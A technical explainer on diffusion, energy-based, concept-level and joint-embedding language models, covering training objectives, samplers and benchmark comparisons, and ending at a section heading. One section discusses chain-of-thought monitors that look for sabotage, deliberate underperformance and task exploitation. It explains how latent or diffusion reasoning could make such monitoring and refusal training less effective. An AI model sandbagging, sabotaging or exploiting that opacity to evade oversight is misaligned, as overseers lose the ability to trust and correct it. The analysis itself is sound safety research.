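# Alternatives to autoregressive transformers for language: diffusion, energy-based, concept-level and joint-embedding models, and what they mean for AI safety

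## What these proposals change and what they keep

A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text and then use to produce more text. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all leading models in 2026 are transformers, a type of network that stacks layers of an operation called attention. Almost all are also autoregressive, which means they write one token at a time, basing each on all the tokens before it.

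Diffusion language models draft a whole passage and refine it over several steps. Concept models predict the next sentence, represented as a list of numbers, rather than the next word. Energy-based models score how well a candidate answer fits and search for one with a good score. Joint-embedding models learn to predict a representation of a text instead of the text itself. Most of these models still contain a transformer, although they are often called "non-transformer architectures". Exactly what each one changes matters for AI safety, because researchers developed the current methods for reading and controlling language models around models that write one token at a time.

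### Next-token prediction

Take a passage as a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole passage into one factor per token:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

For "the cat sat", this is the probability of "the" as an opening, times that of "cat" after "the", times that of "sat" after "the cat". The equation is exact for any distribution over texts, so working from left to right would introduce no error in a model that got every factor right. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters to raise the probability it assigns to each next token in real text.

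To compute a factor, a transformer first looks up an embedding for every token so far, which is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token. In each layer, attention calculates a weight for each pair of positions and mixes their vectors in proportion to the weights, so every position can gather information from others. An autoregressive transformer blocks attention to later positions, because otherwise it could copy the token it is supposed to predict during training. A small feedforward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network turns the last position's vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again.

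An autoregressive transformer can train on every position of a text in parallel, because the true text already exists and a single pass yields a prediction at each position. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, calls this approach an extremely scalable recipe. Generation is sequential because each prediction depends on the tokens already chosen, so a reply of 500 tokens ordinarily takes 500 passes. For each pass the hardware must move the model's weights from memory to the processor, and according to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, this transfer takes most of the time. Much of the processor's capacity therefore goes unused. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) found that a step over 256 tokens took only 3.2 times as long as a step over one. Companies that serve many users at once can share each transfer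 among them, but a system serving a single user can't.

Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, describe other problems besides speed. An autoregressive model cannot revise what it has written, so a small early error can grow over a long text. They also consider tokens too large for counting letters and too small for planning an argument. Choosing the most likely token at each step also may not produce the most likely passage. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, while token B has a probability of 0.4 and one continuation that follows it with a probability of 0.9. A program that always chooses the most likely token starts with A and produces a passage with a probability of 0.06, while the best passage through B has a probability of 0.36.

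That example, however, is an argument against a way of picking tokens, not against the equation itself. Wyatt and colleagues also cite evidence that the network encodes information about tokens beyond the next one. Future Lens, a 2023 study by Pal and colleagues, applied simple linear readouts to the middle layers of GPT-J-6B and could predict two or three tokens ahead. On this reading, the bottleneck is having to express everything one token at a time, and there is little reason to abandon the transformer.

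### Four separate choices

The phrase "non-transformer architecture" conflates the network, the order of generation, the unit the model predicts and the form of its output. A designer can change any one of these and keep much of the rest.

The main rival to the transformer as a network is the recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, its hidden state. State-space models are a modern version. In the simplest form they update the state h and produce an output y by

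hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ,  yₜ = C hₜ

where xₜ is the current input and training sets the matrices A, B and C. Mamba, a state-space model by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, lets part of this calculation depend on the current token, so that the network can retain some inputs and ignore others. Its cost grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas attention compares every pair of positions and its cost grows with the square of the length. The price is that a summary of fixed size must drop details that a transformer could look up again.

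Mamba replaces the transformer network, but a Mamba language model still predicts the next token and writes from left to right. LLM-JEPA is a training method that alters the task, and its developers applied it to Llama 3 and Gemma 2, which are ordinary transformers. Wyatt and colleagues nevertheless list both in the same category, as architectures that sidestep next-token prediction.

Diffusion models change the order of generation. LLaDA starts from a passage of blanks and fills them in over several steps. DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, starts from a "canvas" of 256 random tokens, revises the whole canvas in each denoising step, and moves on to the next block once this one has settled. The main change to the network is that every position in the canvas can attend to every other, including later ones. The developers made DiffusionGemma by retraining an existing Gemma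 4 model, and the finished weights still run as an autoregressive model in the original architecture. Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues state in *Mercury* that Mercury, a commercial diffusion model from the company Inception, also uses a transformer.

A model can predict units larger than a token. The Large Concept Model predicts a vector for the whole next sentence, and a separate decoder turns the vector into words. LLM-JEPA is named after the joint-embedding predictive architecture, in which a model learns to predict the representation of a missing or related input. In addition to ordinary training, LLM-JEPA trains the model to predict the embedding of one text, such as a program's code, from the embedding of another with the same meaning, such as a description of the program.

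The unit a model predicts limits the form its output can take. Softmax needs a list of all the options, which is feasible for tokens but, as Dieleman notes, not for anything much larger. DiffusionGemma has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so a canvas of 256 tokens could hold roughly 10¹³⁸⁷ different texts. The model therefore gives each position its own distribution over the vocabulary. An energy-based model drops the requirement that scores add to one. It assigns an input and a candidate answer a single number, the energy E, which is low when the two fit together. Converting energies into probabilities would require computing exp(−E)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all candidates, and the approach is meant to avoid computing Z. In Energy-Based Transformers, a transformer calculates the energy, and the model reaches a prediction by adjusting the candidate to lower it.

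| Proposal | Network | Order of generation | Unit predicted | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model (e.g. Gemma 4) | Transformer | Left to right | Token | Probability |
| Mamba | State-space network | Left to right | Token | Probability |
| LLaDA | Transformer | Blanks filled in over several steps | Token | Probability per position |
| DiffusionGemma | Transformer | Parallel within a canvas, canvases left to right | Token | Probability per position |
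| Mercury | Transformer | Parallel refinement | Token | Probability per position |
| Energy-Based Transformers | Transformer | Left to right in the language version, several steps per prediction | Token | Energy |
| Large Concept Model | Transformer | Left to right, by sentence | Sentence vector | Vector, which a decoder turns into text |
| LLM-JEPA | Transformer | Left to right | Token, plus an embedding during training | Probability |

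### The position in late 2026

Autoregressive models lead on quality. DiffusionGemma allows an unusually direct comparison because the same weights can generate text by diffusion or from left to right. On AIME 2026, a competition mathematics test, the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives scores of 69.1% for diffusion, 84.2% for the same weights writing left to right, and 88.3% for the Gemma 4 model they were retrained from. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the scores are 73.2%, 79.8% and 82.3%. Retraining therefore accounts for some of the loss, but most of it appears only when the model generates by diffusion. These results come from one model, which its developers had tuned to finish in few steps, and a slower sampler might narrow the gap.

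Diffusion's advantage is speed. DiffusionGemma generates 1,479 tokens per second for a single request, compared with 303 for Gemma 4 with a standard acceleration technique. The advantage shrinks as a server gets busier, and from about 32 simultaneous requests the autoregressive model processes more text in total. In *DiffusionGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) recommend standard Gemma 4 when quality is the priority.

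Inception makes a stronger claim for Mercury 3, which it announced on October 19, 2026. Its *Diffusion at Scale* reports 1,068 tokens per second and better results than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks. Those are OpenAI's and Anthropic's small, fast models, and Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, likewise places Mercury 3 level with the two companies' low- and mid-tier models. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, also cautions that the benchmark results are Inception's own.

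Energy-based, concept-level and joint-embedding language models remain at research scale. Work on state-space networks began earlier, but in 2025 Wyatt and colleagues still found few large applications of them in general-purpose language processing. Dieleman, who works on diffusion models at Google DeepMind, warns that their samplers can trade diversity for quality, so one model may look better than another only because its developers chose a different setting. He thinks diffusion and autoregression may well coexist, sometimes in one system. For example, a diffusion model can draft several tokens for an autoregressive model to check in a single pass.

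### Reading a model and controlling it

Interpretability means finding out what a model computes and why. Researchers can read a model's activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer while it runs. They fit simple readouts to these vectors, as in Future Lens, or use sparse autoencoders, which split the activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Every design in the table has activations, so none rules these tools out. But a diffusion model computes fresh activations for the same position at each denoising step, and a concept model has activations that stand for sentences, so researchers may need to change where or when they apply tools that work on autoregressive models.

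An observer can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak describes automated monitors that scan this text for signs of sabotage, deliberate underperformance in tests or attempts to exploit a flaw in the task. Their value depends on monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from the written output what drove the model's behaviour.

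Korbak is optimistic because of how transformers are built. Within one pass, information moves only upward through the layers, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can compute. A result from an upper layer can re-enter the lower layers only at a later position, after the model has turned it into a token. A sufficiently long calculation must therefore run through the written text. Korbak concedes that written reasoning is not always faithful, but suspects that many of the bad examples come from tasks easy enough for the model to solve without it. The structural argument is good evidence that the tokens carry the computation, but weaker evidence that they mean what they appear to mean. Korbak expects that heavy reinforcement learning may make them less legible as English.

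He thinks the most worrying threat to monitorability is probably a move from transformers to architectures that reason in vectors. But by his own argument, monitorability depends on whether each step has to pass through tokens. A transformer that passes vectors from one step to the next (latent reasoning) is not subject to the cap, even though its attention layers are unchanged. DiffusionGemma, a transformer throughout, passes a vector based on its previous guess to the next denoising step. Researchers measure such differences by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through a state that people can read.

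The other safety problem is controllability, which includes getting a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for declining. An autoregressive model generates the opening words of a refusal first and conditions the rest on them. A diffusion model may generate the end of a reply before its beginning, so training that works mainly through the opening words may not carry over.

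To steer a model, researchers look for a direction in its activations that corresponds to some behaviour, such as refusing, and add or subtract that direction while the model runs. They can do this at each new token in an autoregressive model, but in a diffusion model they must choose which denoising steps and positions to change, and later steps may undo the effect.

Developers may also want a reply to obey a constraint, such as keeping to a format or containing a given phrase. An autoregressive model can forbid particular tokens as it writes, but it cannot go back and change earlier ones. Diffusion looks better suited to this because it can revise, and the developers of Diffusion-LM, an early model from 2022, promoted it for this reason. Sudoku is a simple test because every entry constrains the others. DiffusionGemma as released solved none of the puzzles its developers set, even though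 it could revise its entries. After it learned the task through light additional training, it solved 84.4%.

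## LLaDA: generating text by filling in masked words

LLaDA is an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model from Renmin University of China and Ant Group. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained it from scratch to test whether the abilities of large language models depend on writing from left to right. It is a transformer similar to Meta's Llama 3, but its attention runs in both directions and it is trained to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a passage.

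### The training objective

Training starts with a passage x₀ of L tokens. The program draws a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and then replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability t, deciding separately for each one. At t = 0.2, "the cat sat on the mat" typically loses one word, and at t = 0.9 it loses nearly all of them. The transformer receives the damaged passage xₜ and outputs a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every masked position. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

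Loss(θ) = −E [ (1/t) · Σ log p_θ(x₀ⁱ | xₜ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, the sum runs over the masked positions i, and E is the average over passages, values of t and random choices of mask. The logarithm is close to zero when the model gives the true token a high probability and very negative when it gives it a low one.

The factor 1/t corrects for the number of masked tokens. A passage has about tL of them, so without the correction heavily masked passages would dominate the loss because their sums contain more terms. Dividing by t scales each sum up to the size it would have if all L tokens were masked.

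This weighting also connects the loss to the probability of the whole passage. The chain rule works in any order: the probability of "the cat sat" also equals that of "sat" in third place, times that of "the" in first place given "sat", times that of "cat" given both. Imagine a model that reveals a passage one token at a time in a random order. When l tokens are still hidden, the next one to appear is equally likely to be any of them, so the expected cost of that step is the average of −log p over the l hidden tokens. Adding these averages for every l from L down to 1 gives the expected cost of the passage. Training does not have to calculate all L terms, because it can pick one value of l at random and multiply by L:

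E [ (L/l) · Σ −log p_θ(x₀ⁱ | visible tokens) ]

Since l/L is the share of hidden tokens, L/l plays the same role as 1/t. Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024) proved in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* that the masked-diffusion loss and this any-order loss are equivalent. They describe the result as an ensemble of autoregressive models that use different orders.

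The loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, the standard measure of how badly a model fits its data. A random-order model can generate the same passage in many orders, and its probability for the passage is the average of the probabilities under each order. The loss instead averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities, which never gives a smaller result than taking the negative logarithm of their average (Jensen's inequality). Suppose a two-token passage has a probability of 1/2 in one order and 1/8 in the other. The average probability is 5/16, whose negative logarithm is 1.68 bits, while the separate negative logarithms are 1 and 3 bits, which average 2 bits. The two results are equal only if the network assigns the passage the same probability in every order.

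Reducing the loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the model's negative log-likelihood. This makes diffusion models harder to compare with autoregressive models, because researchers can compute an autoregressive model's likelihood exactly but have only a bound for a diffusion model.

Google's BERT, a 2018 model for analysing text, also learned by restoring masked tokens, but it hid a fixed share of them, so it was never trained on nearly empty passages. LLaDA trains on every level of masking from none to all, which covers every stage of generation. The network does not need the masking level t as an input, because the correct distribution for a hidden token depends only on the visible tokens.

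LLaDA's developers trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens, of which about 61% were English, 28% code and 11% Chinese. They then fine-tuned it on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses, masking only the responses.

### The sampler

To answer a prompt, the sampler appends a response consisting only of masks. The user sets the response's length and the number of denoising steps. In each step, the transformer predicts every masked token at once, and the sampler keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. To go from a masking level t to a lower level s, it re-masks a share s/t of the new predictions. With eight positions and four steps, the levels are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The transformer first predicts all eight tokens, and the sampler re-masks six. The transformer then predicts those six, and the sampler re-masks four. This continues until no masks remain, with two more tokens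 kept in each step.

In principle, the sampler should choose at random which predictions to keep, to match the random masking in training. LLaDA instead keeps the predictions with the highest probability. Nie, Zhu and colleagues found that this consistently works better, and they suspect it improves accuracy by making the output less diverse. With this change, LLaDA doesn't sample from exactly the distribution whose likelihood the training loss bounds.

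Once the sampler keeps a token, it never masks that token again. The model can predict "river" for a position in one step and "bank" in the next, but only if the sampler has not yet kept a token there. Like an autoregressive model, LLaDA therefore cannot correct a wrong token after keeping it. Its advantage is that it can fill in the easy positions first and leave the hard ones for later.

Each LLaDA step passes only the partly filled text to the next step, not the discarded predictions or the network's activations. An observer can therefore read everything that carries over between steps, though the words may appear in an order that has little to do with the order of the argument.

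Each step in LLaDA takes a lot of computation because every new token can affect every position, so the standard sampler recalculates the whole passage. An autoregressive model can store its calculations for earlier tokens, because later tokens cannot affect them. LLaDA's sampler gains speed only by settling several tokens per step. For the main benchmark results, though, its developers set the number of steps equal to the output length, or one token per step. Those scores therefore show the model's quality without the speed that motivates much of the interest in diffusion.

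Details of the sampler can change the results considerably. The developers had padded short responses in the fine-tuning data with end-of-text markers, and the model learned to predict these markers with high confidence. A sampler that keeps confident predictions first therefore cuts the response short. The developers also tried generating the response in blocks from left to right, with diffusion inside each block. This raised LLaDA's score from 69.4 to 78.6 on GSM8K, which contains school-level math word problems, and from 31.9 to 42.2 on MATH, which contains competition problems.

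### The cost of filling positions in parallel

If the sampler fills several positions in one step, it draws from the product of their separate distributions,

p_θ(x₀ | xₜ) = ∏ p_θ(x₀ⁱ | xₜ)

which treats the missing tokens as independent of one another. They rarely are. Suppose a sentence ends with two masked words, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. The correct distribution for the first word is "New" or "Los" with a probability of 1/2 each, and for the second it is "York" or "Angeles" with a probability of 1/2 each. Independent draws produce four pairs, each with a probability of 1/4: "New York", "Los Angeles", "New Angeles" and "Los York". Half the draws are impossible pairs.

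The error comes from drawing the two words in the same step. More training would not help, because both distributions are already correct. If the sampler fills in "New" first and runs the network again, the probability of "York" rises to 1.

Always taking the most likely word can also produce a mismatched pair. Suppose "New York" has probability 0.4, and "San Diego", "San Jose" and "San Antonio" have 0.2 each. The most likely first word is "San", at 0.6, and the most likely second word is "York", at 0.4, so a sampler that fills both positions at once writes "San York". LLaDA's rule avoids this if it keeps only one word per step, because it keeps "San", the more confident prediction, and then predicts the second word again. If it keeps more words per step, it could still write "San York".

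How much such errors matter depends on the measure. One common measure is perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is per token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. If the first example, with its two equally likely cities, appears in an otherwise perfect passage of 1,000 tokens, parallel filling gives each valid version half the probability it should have, a loss of one bit. Spread over 1,000 tokens, this raises the model's perplexity by only about 0.07%, even though half of all the passages contain a city that does not exist.

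Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, proved results for both ways of counting. They define the token error rate as perplexity, and the sequence error rate as the probability that a model generates a sequence not allowed in the target language. Their result for the token error rate covers n-gram languages, in which each token depends only on the n − 1 before it. A well-trained masked diffusion model can come within a small margin of the best possible perplexity in on the order of (n − 1)/εⁿ passes, where ε controls the margin. This number does not depend on the length of the text, so for a long enough text, diffusion needs far fewer passes than an autoregressive model. The number can still be large. For n = 3 and ε = 0.1, the expression equals 2,000.

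The result for whole sequences is the opposite. Feng and colleagues constructed a language with 16 tokens from a hidden Markov model, a random process in which an unseen state produces each token and then changes to another state. For some constant C, a model that generates a text of length L in this language in C·L steps still gets more than half of its sequences wrong. The number of steps needed to do better therefore grows at least in proportion to the length, as it does for an autoregressive model, and each diffusion step takes more computation.

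Their experiments show the same split. On artificial languages with sequences of up to 512 tokens, diffusion models needed about 64 steps to match the perplexity of autoregressive models and were 1.57 times as fast. Their sequence error rate fell much more slowly as steps were added, and was still above zero at 2,048 steps, while the autoregressive models made no sequence errors. In ordinary English, a small diffusion model matched the perplexity of GPT-2 medium on 1,024-token texts with only 32 steps, but it was just 2.28 times as fast because each step takes much longer. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters dropped sharply once it had fewer steps than the answer had tokens.

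*Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) gives a bound that helps explain both results. After T steps, the sampling error is at most proportional to 1/T times the sum, over all tokens, of the mutual information between each token and the rest of the text. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the example with two equally likely cities, knowing either word determines the other, so each contributes one bit and the sum is two bits. A longer text usually has a larger sum, so keeping the error for the whole text constant takes more steps, but a fixed number of steps can keep the error per token low. Imperfect training also adds error that more steps can't remove.

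The lower bound of Feng and colleagues applies to one artificial language and a sampler that chooses at random which predictions to keep. LLaDA keeps its most confident predictions, which may work better on real text, where many tokens are almost certain from their context and can safely be filled in together. But mathematics and code contain long chains of steps in which one wrong token spoils the result, and parallel filling helps least there. Their analysis also doesn't cover models such as DiffusionGemma, which can revise any position.

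### From D3PM to LLaDA

Diffusion first succeeded in image generation, where a model learns to remove numerical noise from pictures. For text, researchers tried adding the same kind of noise to token embeddings. According to Nie, Zhu and colleagues, one such model with a billion parameters may need 64 times the training computation of a comparable autoregressive model. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman suggests that a method needing nearly 100 times the computation was hard to take seriously in 2023, when researchers still judged models mainly by the computation needed to train them and paid less attention to the computation needed to run them. He thinks this could be why the field turned to discrete methods late that year, though he calls the explanation highly speculative.

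Discrete methods corrupt the tokens themselves. Austin and colleagues introduced D3PM, an early model of this type, in 2021. Lou, Meng and Ermon introduced SEDD in 2023. Its masked version reached perplexities similar to those of autoregressive models the size of GPT-2. In 2024 Sahoo and colleagues, with MDLM, and two other groups working in parallel supplied the theory behind the weighted loss that LLaDA uses.

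It was still unclear whether masked diffusion would work well at larger scales. An earlier study by some of LLaDA's developers had estimated that a masked model needs 16 times as much computation as an autoregressive one to reach the same likelihood. Masked training is less efficient partly because t is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, so an average training passage has only half its tokens masked and supplies half as many predictions as it would to an autoregressive model. The network must also learn to predict tokens in every order instead of one.

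Nie, Zhu and colleagues reply that likelihood is an indirect guide to task performance, and that the figure for diffusion models is only a bound on the true likelihood. They trained LLaDA and autoregressive baselines on the same data and compared them on six benchmarks, with training budgets of 10²⁰ to 10²³ floating-point operations (the earlier study had stopped at 10²⁰). The overall trends were similar, though LLaDA improved faster on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. It trailed on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but the gap narrowed with scale.

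This is the best evidence for LLaDA's central claim, because it holds the data constant. The models are most closely matched at the smallest size, where both have the same architecture and 1.5 billion parameters. The largest comparison is between an 8-billion-parameter LLaDA and an existing autoregressive model with 7 billion parameters. The developers did not fit curves to forecast results for larger models.

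Comparisons with published models are harder to interpret. Before fine-tuning, LLaDA scored 65.9 on MMLU against 65.4 for Llama 3 8B, which had trained on 15 trillion tokens. LLaDA was well ahead on GSM8K (70.3 against 48.7) but well behind on HellaSwag (70.5 against 79.1), a test of choosing the most plausible continuation. LLaDA's developers attribute its relative strengths and weaknesses to differences in training data, so these results are weak evidence about diffusion as a method.

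Autoregressive models that have learned a fact in one direction often fail to retrieve it in the other, a weakness of left-to-right training known as the reversal curse. To test for it, LLaDA's developers took 496 pairs of adjacent lines from famous Chinese poems and asked models for either the next line or the previous one. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4o scored 82.7 forwards and 34.3 backwards, Qwen2.5 7B scored 75.9 and 38.0, and LLaDA scored 48.8 and 42.4. LLaDA's two scores are much closer together, as one would expect from a model that trains on every order. But this is mostly because its forward score is low, and it beats Qwen2.5 by only 4.4 points going backwards.

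### Dream and iLLaDA

Developers can also convert an existing autoregressive model into a diffusion model. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B with a diffusion objective. Qwen2.5 had been trained on 18 trillion tokens, and the conversion took another 0.6 trillion. Dream outperformed LLaDA on most benchmarks, and its developers claim it is better at planning. Because Dream builds on what Qwen2.5 learned by predicting text from left to right, its results don't show how well diffusion training works on its own.

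Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) returned to training from scratch in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*. Their model, iLLaDA, came out in June 2026. It has the same masked objective and roughly the same size as LLaDA, but was trained on 12 trillion tokens. They also replaced the padding with a single end marker after each response, so the model can generate block after block until it produces the marker. The table compares iLLaDA with Qwen2.5 7B before fine-tuning (base) and after training to follow instructions (instruct). BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and HumanEval and MBPP contain short programming problems. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and MMLU-Redux is a corrected one.

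| Benchmark | iLLaDA base | Qwen2.5 base | iLLaDA instruct | Qwen2.5 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.8 | 71.9 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH | 71.3 | 63.9 | – | – |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.8 | 51.5 | – | – |
| HellaSwag | 76.6 | 79.0 | – | – |
| MMLU-Pro | – | – | 52.3 | 56.3 |
| MMLU-Redux | – | – | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K | 81.9 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
| MATH | 38.4 | 41.1 | 56.7 | 75.5 |
| HumanEval | 50.0 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 84.8 |
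| MBPP | 57.8 | 63.6 | 58.0 | 79.2 |
| Average | 63.9 | 63.3 | 67.1 | 77.1 |

The iLLaDA base model used a third less data than Qwen2.5 and scores either about level with it or several points behind, depending on the source of the Qwen2.5 scores. Nie, Min and colleagues took theirs from the Dream paper, which puts the two models about level. The original LLaDA paper quotes higher scores from Qwen's own report, which average 69.6 on the same eight benchmarks. Some of these higher scores come from easier settings. On ARC-Challenge, for example, Qwen2.5 had 25 worked examples in its prompt, while LLaDA had none.

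iLLaDA also benefits slightly from a new way of scoring multiple-choice questions. Its developers reveal each candidate answer token by token, starting with the token to which the model gives the highest probability, and add up the log-probabilities. Compared with scoring by the likelihood bound, this adds 0.6 points on ARC-Challenge and 2.3 on HellaSwag. Without those gains, iLLaDA's lead in the average would shrink from 0.6 points to about 0.3.

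After instruction training, iLLaDA falls ten points behind Qwen2.5. Its developers believe the gap is largely due to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 went through after supervised fine-tuning and iLLaDA did not. The table fits this explanation, since the largest gaps are in competition mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and reward correct ones. From base to instruct, Qwen2.5 gains 15.6 points on MBPP while iLLaDA gains 0.2. But the two models also had different supervised data, and iLLaDA was already behind on MATH and both programming tests before any fine-tuning. Settling the question would require training iLLaDA with reinforcement learning too.

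Reinforcement learning is less straightforward to apply to LLaDA than to an autoregressive model, because common methods need the probability that the model assigns to its own response. An autoregressive model computes this in one pass. In LLaDA's benchmark scoring, a stable estimate of the bound on a response's probability took up to 128 random maskings. Nie, Min and colleagues list several methods adapted to masked diffusion and expect them to improve iLLaDA, but leave this to future work.

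They also acknowledge that they lacked the computing power to train a matched autoregressive baseline or a model larger than 8 billion parameters. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) extends the LLaDA series to 100 billion parameters.

### Training on repeated data

Developers usually train an autoregressive model on each text only once. Earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same data are almost as good as fresh data. Diffusion models might benefit from many more passes, because masking different tokens creates new prediction problems, whereas an autoregressive model is trained on the same ones every time. A passage of L tokens can be masked in 2ᴸ ways.

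Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, compared masked diffusion and autoregressive models trained repeatedly on the same limited data. Diffusion made better use of the repetition and overtook the autoregressive models, but only beyond a certain amount of computation. Ni and colleagues found a similar crossover and reported that diffusion models could keep improving through 96 passes over a billion tokens. A developer with plenty of text and limited computing power would therefore still do better with an autoregressive model, while one who has run out of text but has computing power to spare might prefer diffusion.

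*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) disputes the cause. It attributes the gain mainly to token dropout, the random removal of tokens from the input, which masking does automatically. Developers can add similar randomness to an autoregressive model. In this study, autoregressive models trained with dropout and weight decay (a penalty that keeps parameters small) used repeated data at least as efficiently as diffusion models. If this holds at larger scales, a shortage of text would be a reason to change how developers regularise their models, but would not by itself favour diffusion.

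iLLaDA's developers made 12 passes over their instruction data, and the model's scores on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro generally rose with the number of passes. They see this as the same effect at a later stage of training. They did not run an autoregressive model on the same schedule, however, so their experiment cannot distinguish a benefit of diffusion from a benefit of random masking.

Masking may not be the best way to corrupt text for training. In early comparisons it usually outperformed replacing tokens with random ones, and most scaling research has focused on it. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends that research to other kinds of diffusion. The type of corruption affects what a model learns as well as its efficiency. LLaDA learns to take every visible token as correct, while a model trained on random replacements learns that any visible token could be wrong.

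## DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2: diffusion models built for speed

DiffusionGemma can revise any token in its canvas because it trains on random replacements instead of masks. But Google DeepMind built it mainly for speed, as Inception did with its Mercury models. Both companies use diffusion so that the hardware does more computation each time it fetches the model's weights.

### Memory and arithmetic

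When a pass produces one token, the graphics processor uses each weight it fetches from memory for only one multiplication and one addition. Gemma 4 uses about 3.8 billion weights per token, so at one byte per weight, the processor moves nearly 4 gigabytes to produce a single token. It could do far more arithmetic in the time this takes.

If 256 tokens pass through the network together, each weight can serve many of them. The gain is less than 256-fold, partly because Gemma 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its expert layers contains 128 small networks, called experts, and a token goes through only 8 of them, plus one that all tokens share, so the model uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token. Different tokens need different experts. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, a full canvas needs about 84 per layer, so the processor fetches about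 ten times as many expert weights as it does for one token. But each expert then handles about 24 tokens, and this part of the pass takes only 4.3 times as long as it does for one token.

On one NVIDIA H100 processor, each DiffusionGemma pass takes 13.56 milliseconds and produces an average of 19.74 tokens, or 1,456 tokens per second. Gemma 4 produces one token per pass and 204 per second. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts a few tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, raises Gemma 4's speed to 303 tokens per second, which leaves DiffusionGemma nearly five times as fast. A better drafter might narrow that lead, because speculative decoding produced only 1.4 tokens per pass in the developers' test, and they say the best speculative decoding produces 3 to 6.

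The lead also shrinks on a busy server, where many users share each transfer of the weights. With enough users, arithmetic limits the speed, and diffusion needs much more of it. DiffusionGemma computes all 256 positions in every pass to gain about 20 tokens, or about 13 computations per token, compared with one for Gemma 4. This helps explain the crossover at about 32 simultaneous requests. Google describes DiffusionGemma as strictly for local use with few simultaneous requests, and O'Donoghue and Flennerhag warn that it can cost more to serve in a busy data centre. They also expect a smaller gain on Apple Silicon Macs, which have less computing power relative to their memory speed.

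Long contexts may be an exception. An autoregressive pass must also fetch the KV cache, which stores attention results for earlier text. Each user has a separate cache, so a server can't share this transfer across users as it does with the weights. DiffusionGemma fetches the cache about once every 20 tokens, whereas Gemma 4 fetches it for every token. The developers think this could help with agents that work through long contexts, but they have not tested it under realistic traffic. They also had not tuned their software for large batches, so the crossover may move.

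### Turning Gemma 4 into a diffusion model

Google built DiffusionGemma from the finished version of Gemma 4, which could already follow instructions and reason before answering. Converting it to a diffusion model took less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's own training.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. For each block of 256 tokens, the program draws a noise level t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with probability t. It picks the replacement from the whole vocabulary of V tokens with equal probability, which gives uniform diffusion its name. After this corruption, position i holds token v with probability

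q(xₜⁱ = v | x₀ⁱ) = (1 − t) · 1[v = x₀ⁱ] + t/V

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. At t = 0.3, "the cat sat on the mat" might become "the cat Tuesday on the copper". No mask symbols show the model which words to restore, so its loss covers every position in the block:

Loss(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x₀ⁱ | xₜ, z, H)

Here H is the stored representation of the prompt and any earlier blocks, and z is a set of vectors from the previous denoising step.

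Before this training, Gemma 4 could not denoise text. A moderate amount of training was enough for it to answer well without written reasoning. It needed much more to produce long chains of thought, because at first it tended to repeat words or get stuck in loops.

The model still needed many steps after this stage. Its quality kept rising up to 192 steps per canvas, close to one per token. With a limit of 48 steps, it often fell into loops. On one physics question it derived the right answer, checked it several times and then printed closing parentheses until it ran out of space.

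The second stage combined reinforcement learning with distillation. The model generated answers using many steps, and training rewarded good answers while teaching the model to reach them in fewer steps. This raised the average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by 10 points and increased the number of tokens produced per pass from 5 to nearly 20. It also shortened the output by almost half, whereas reinforcement learning often lengthens an autoregressive model's reasoning.

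### Writing one canvas

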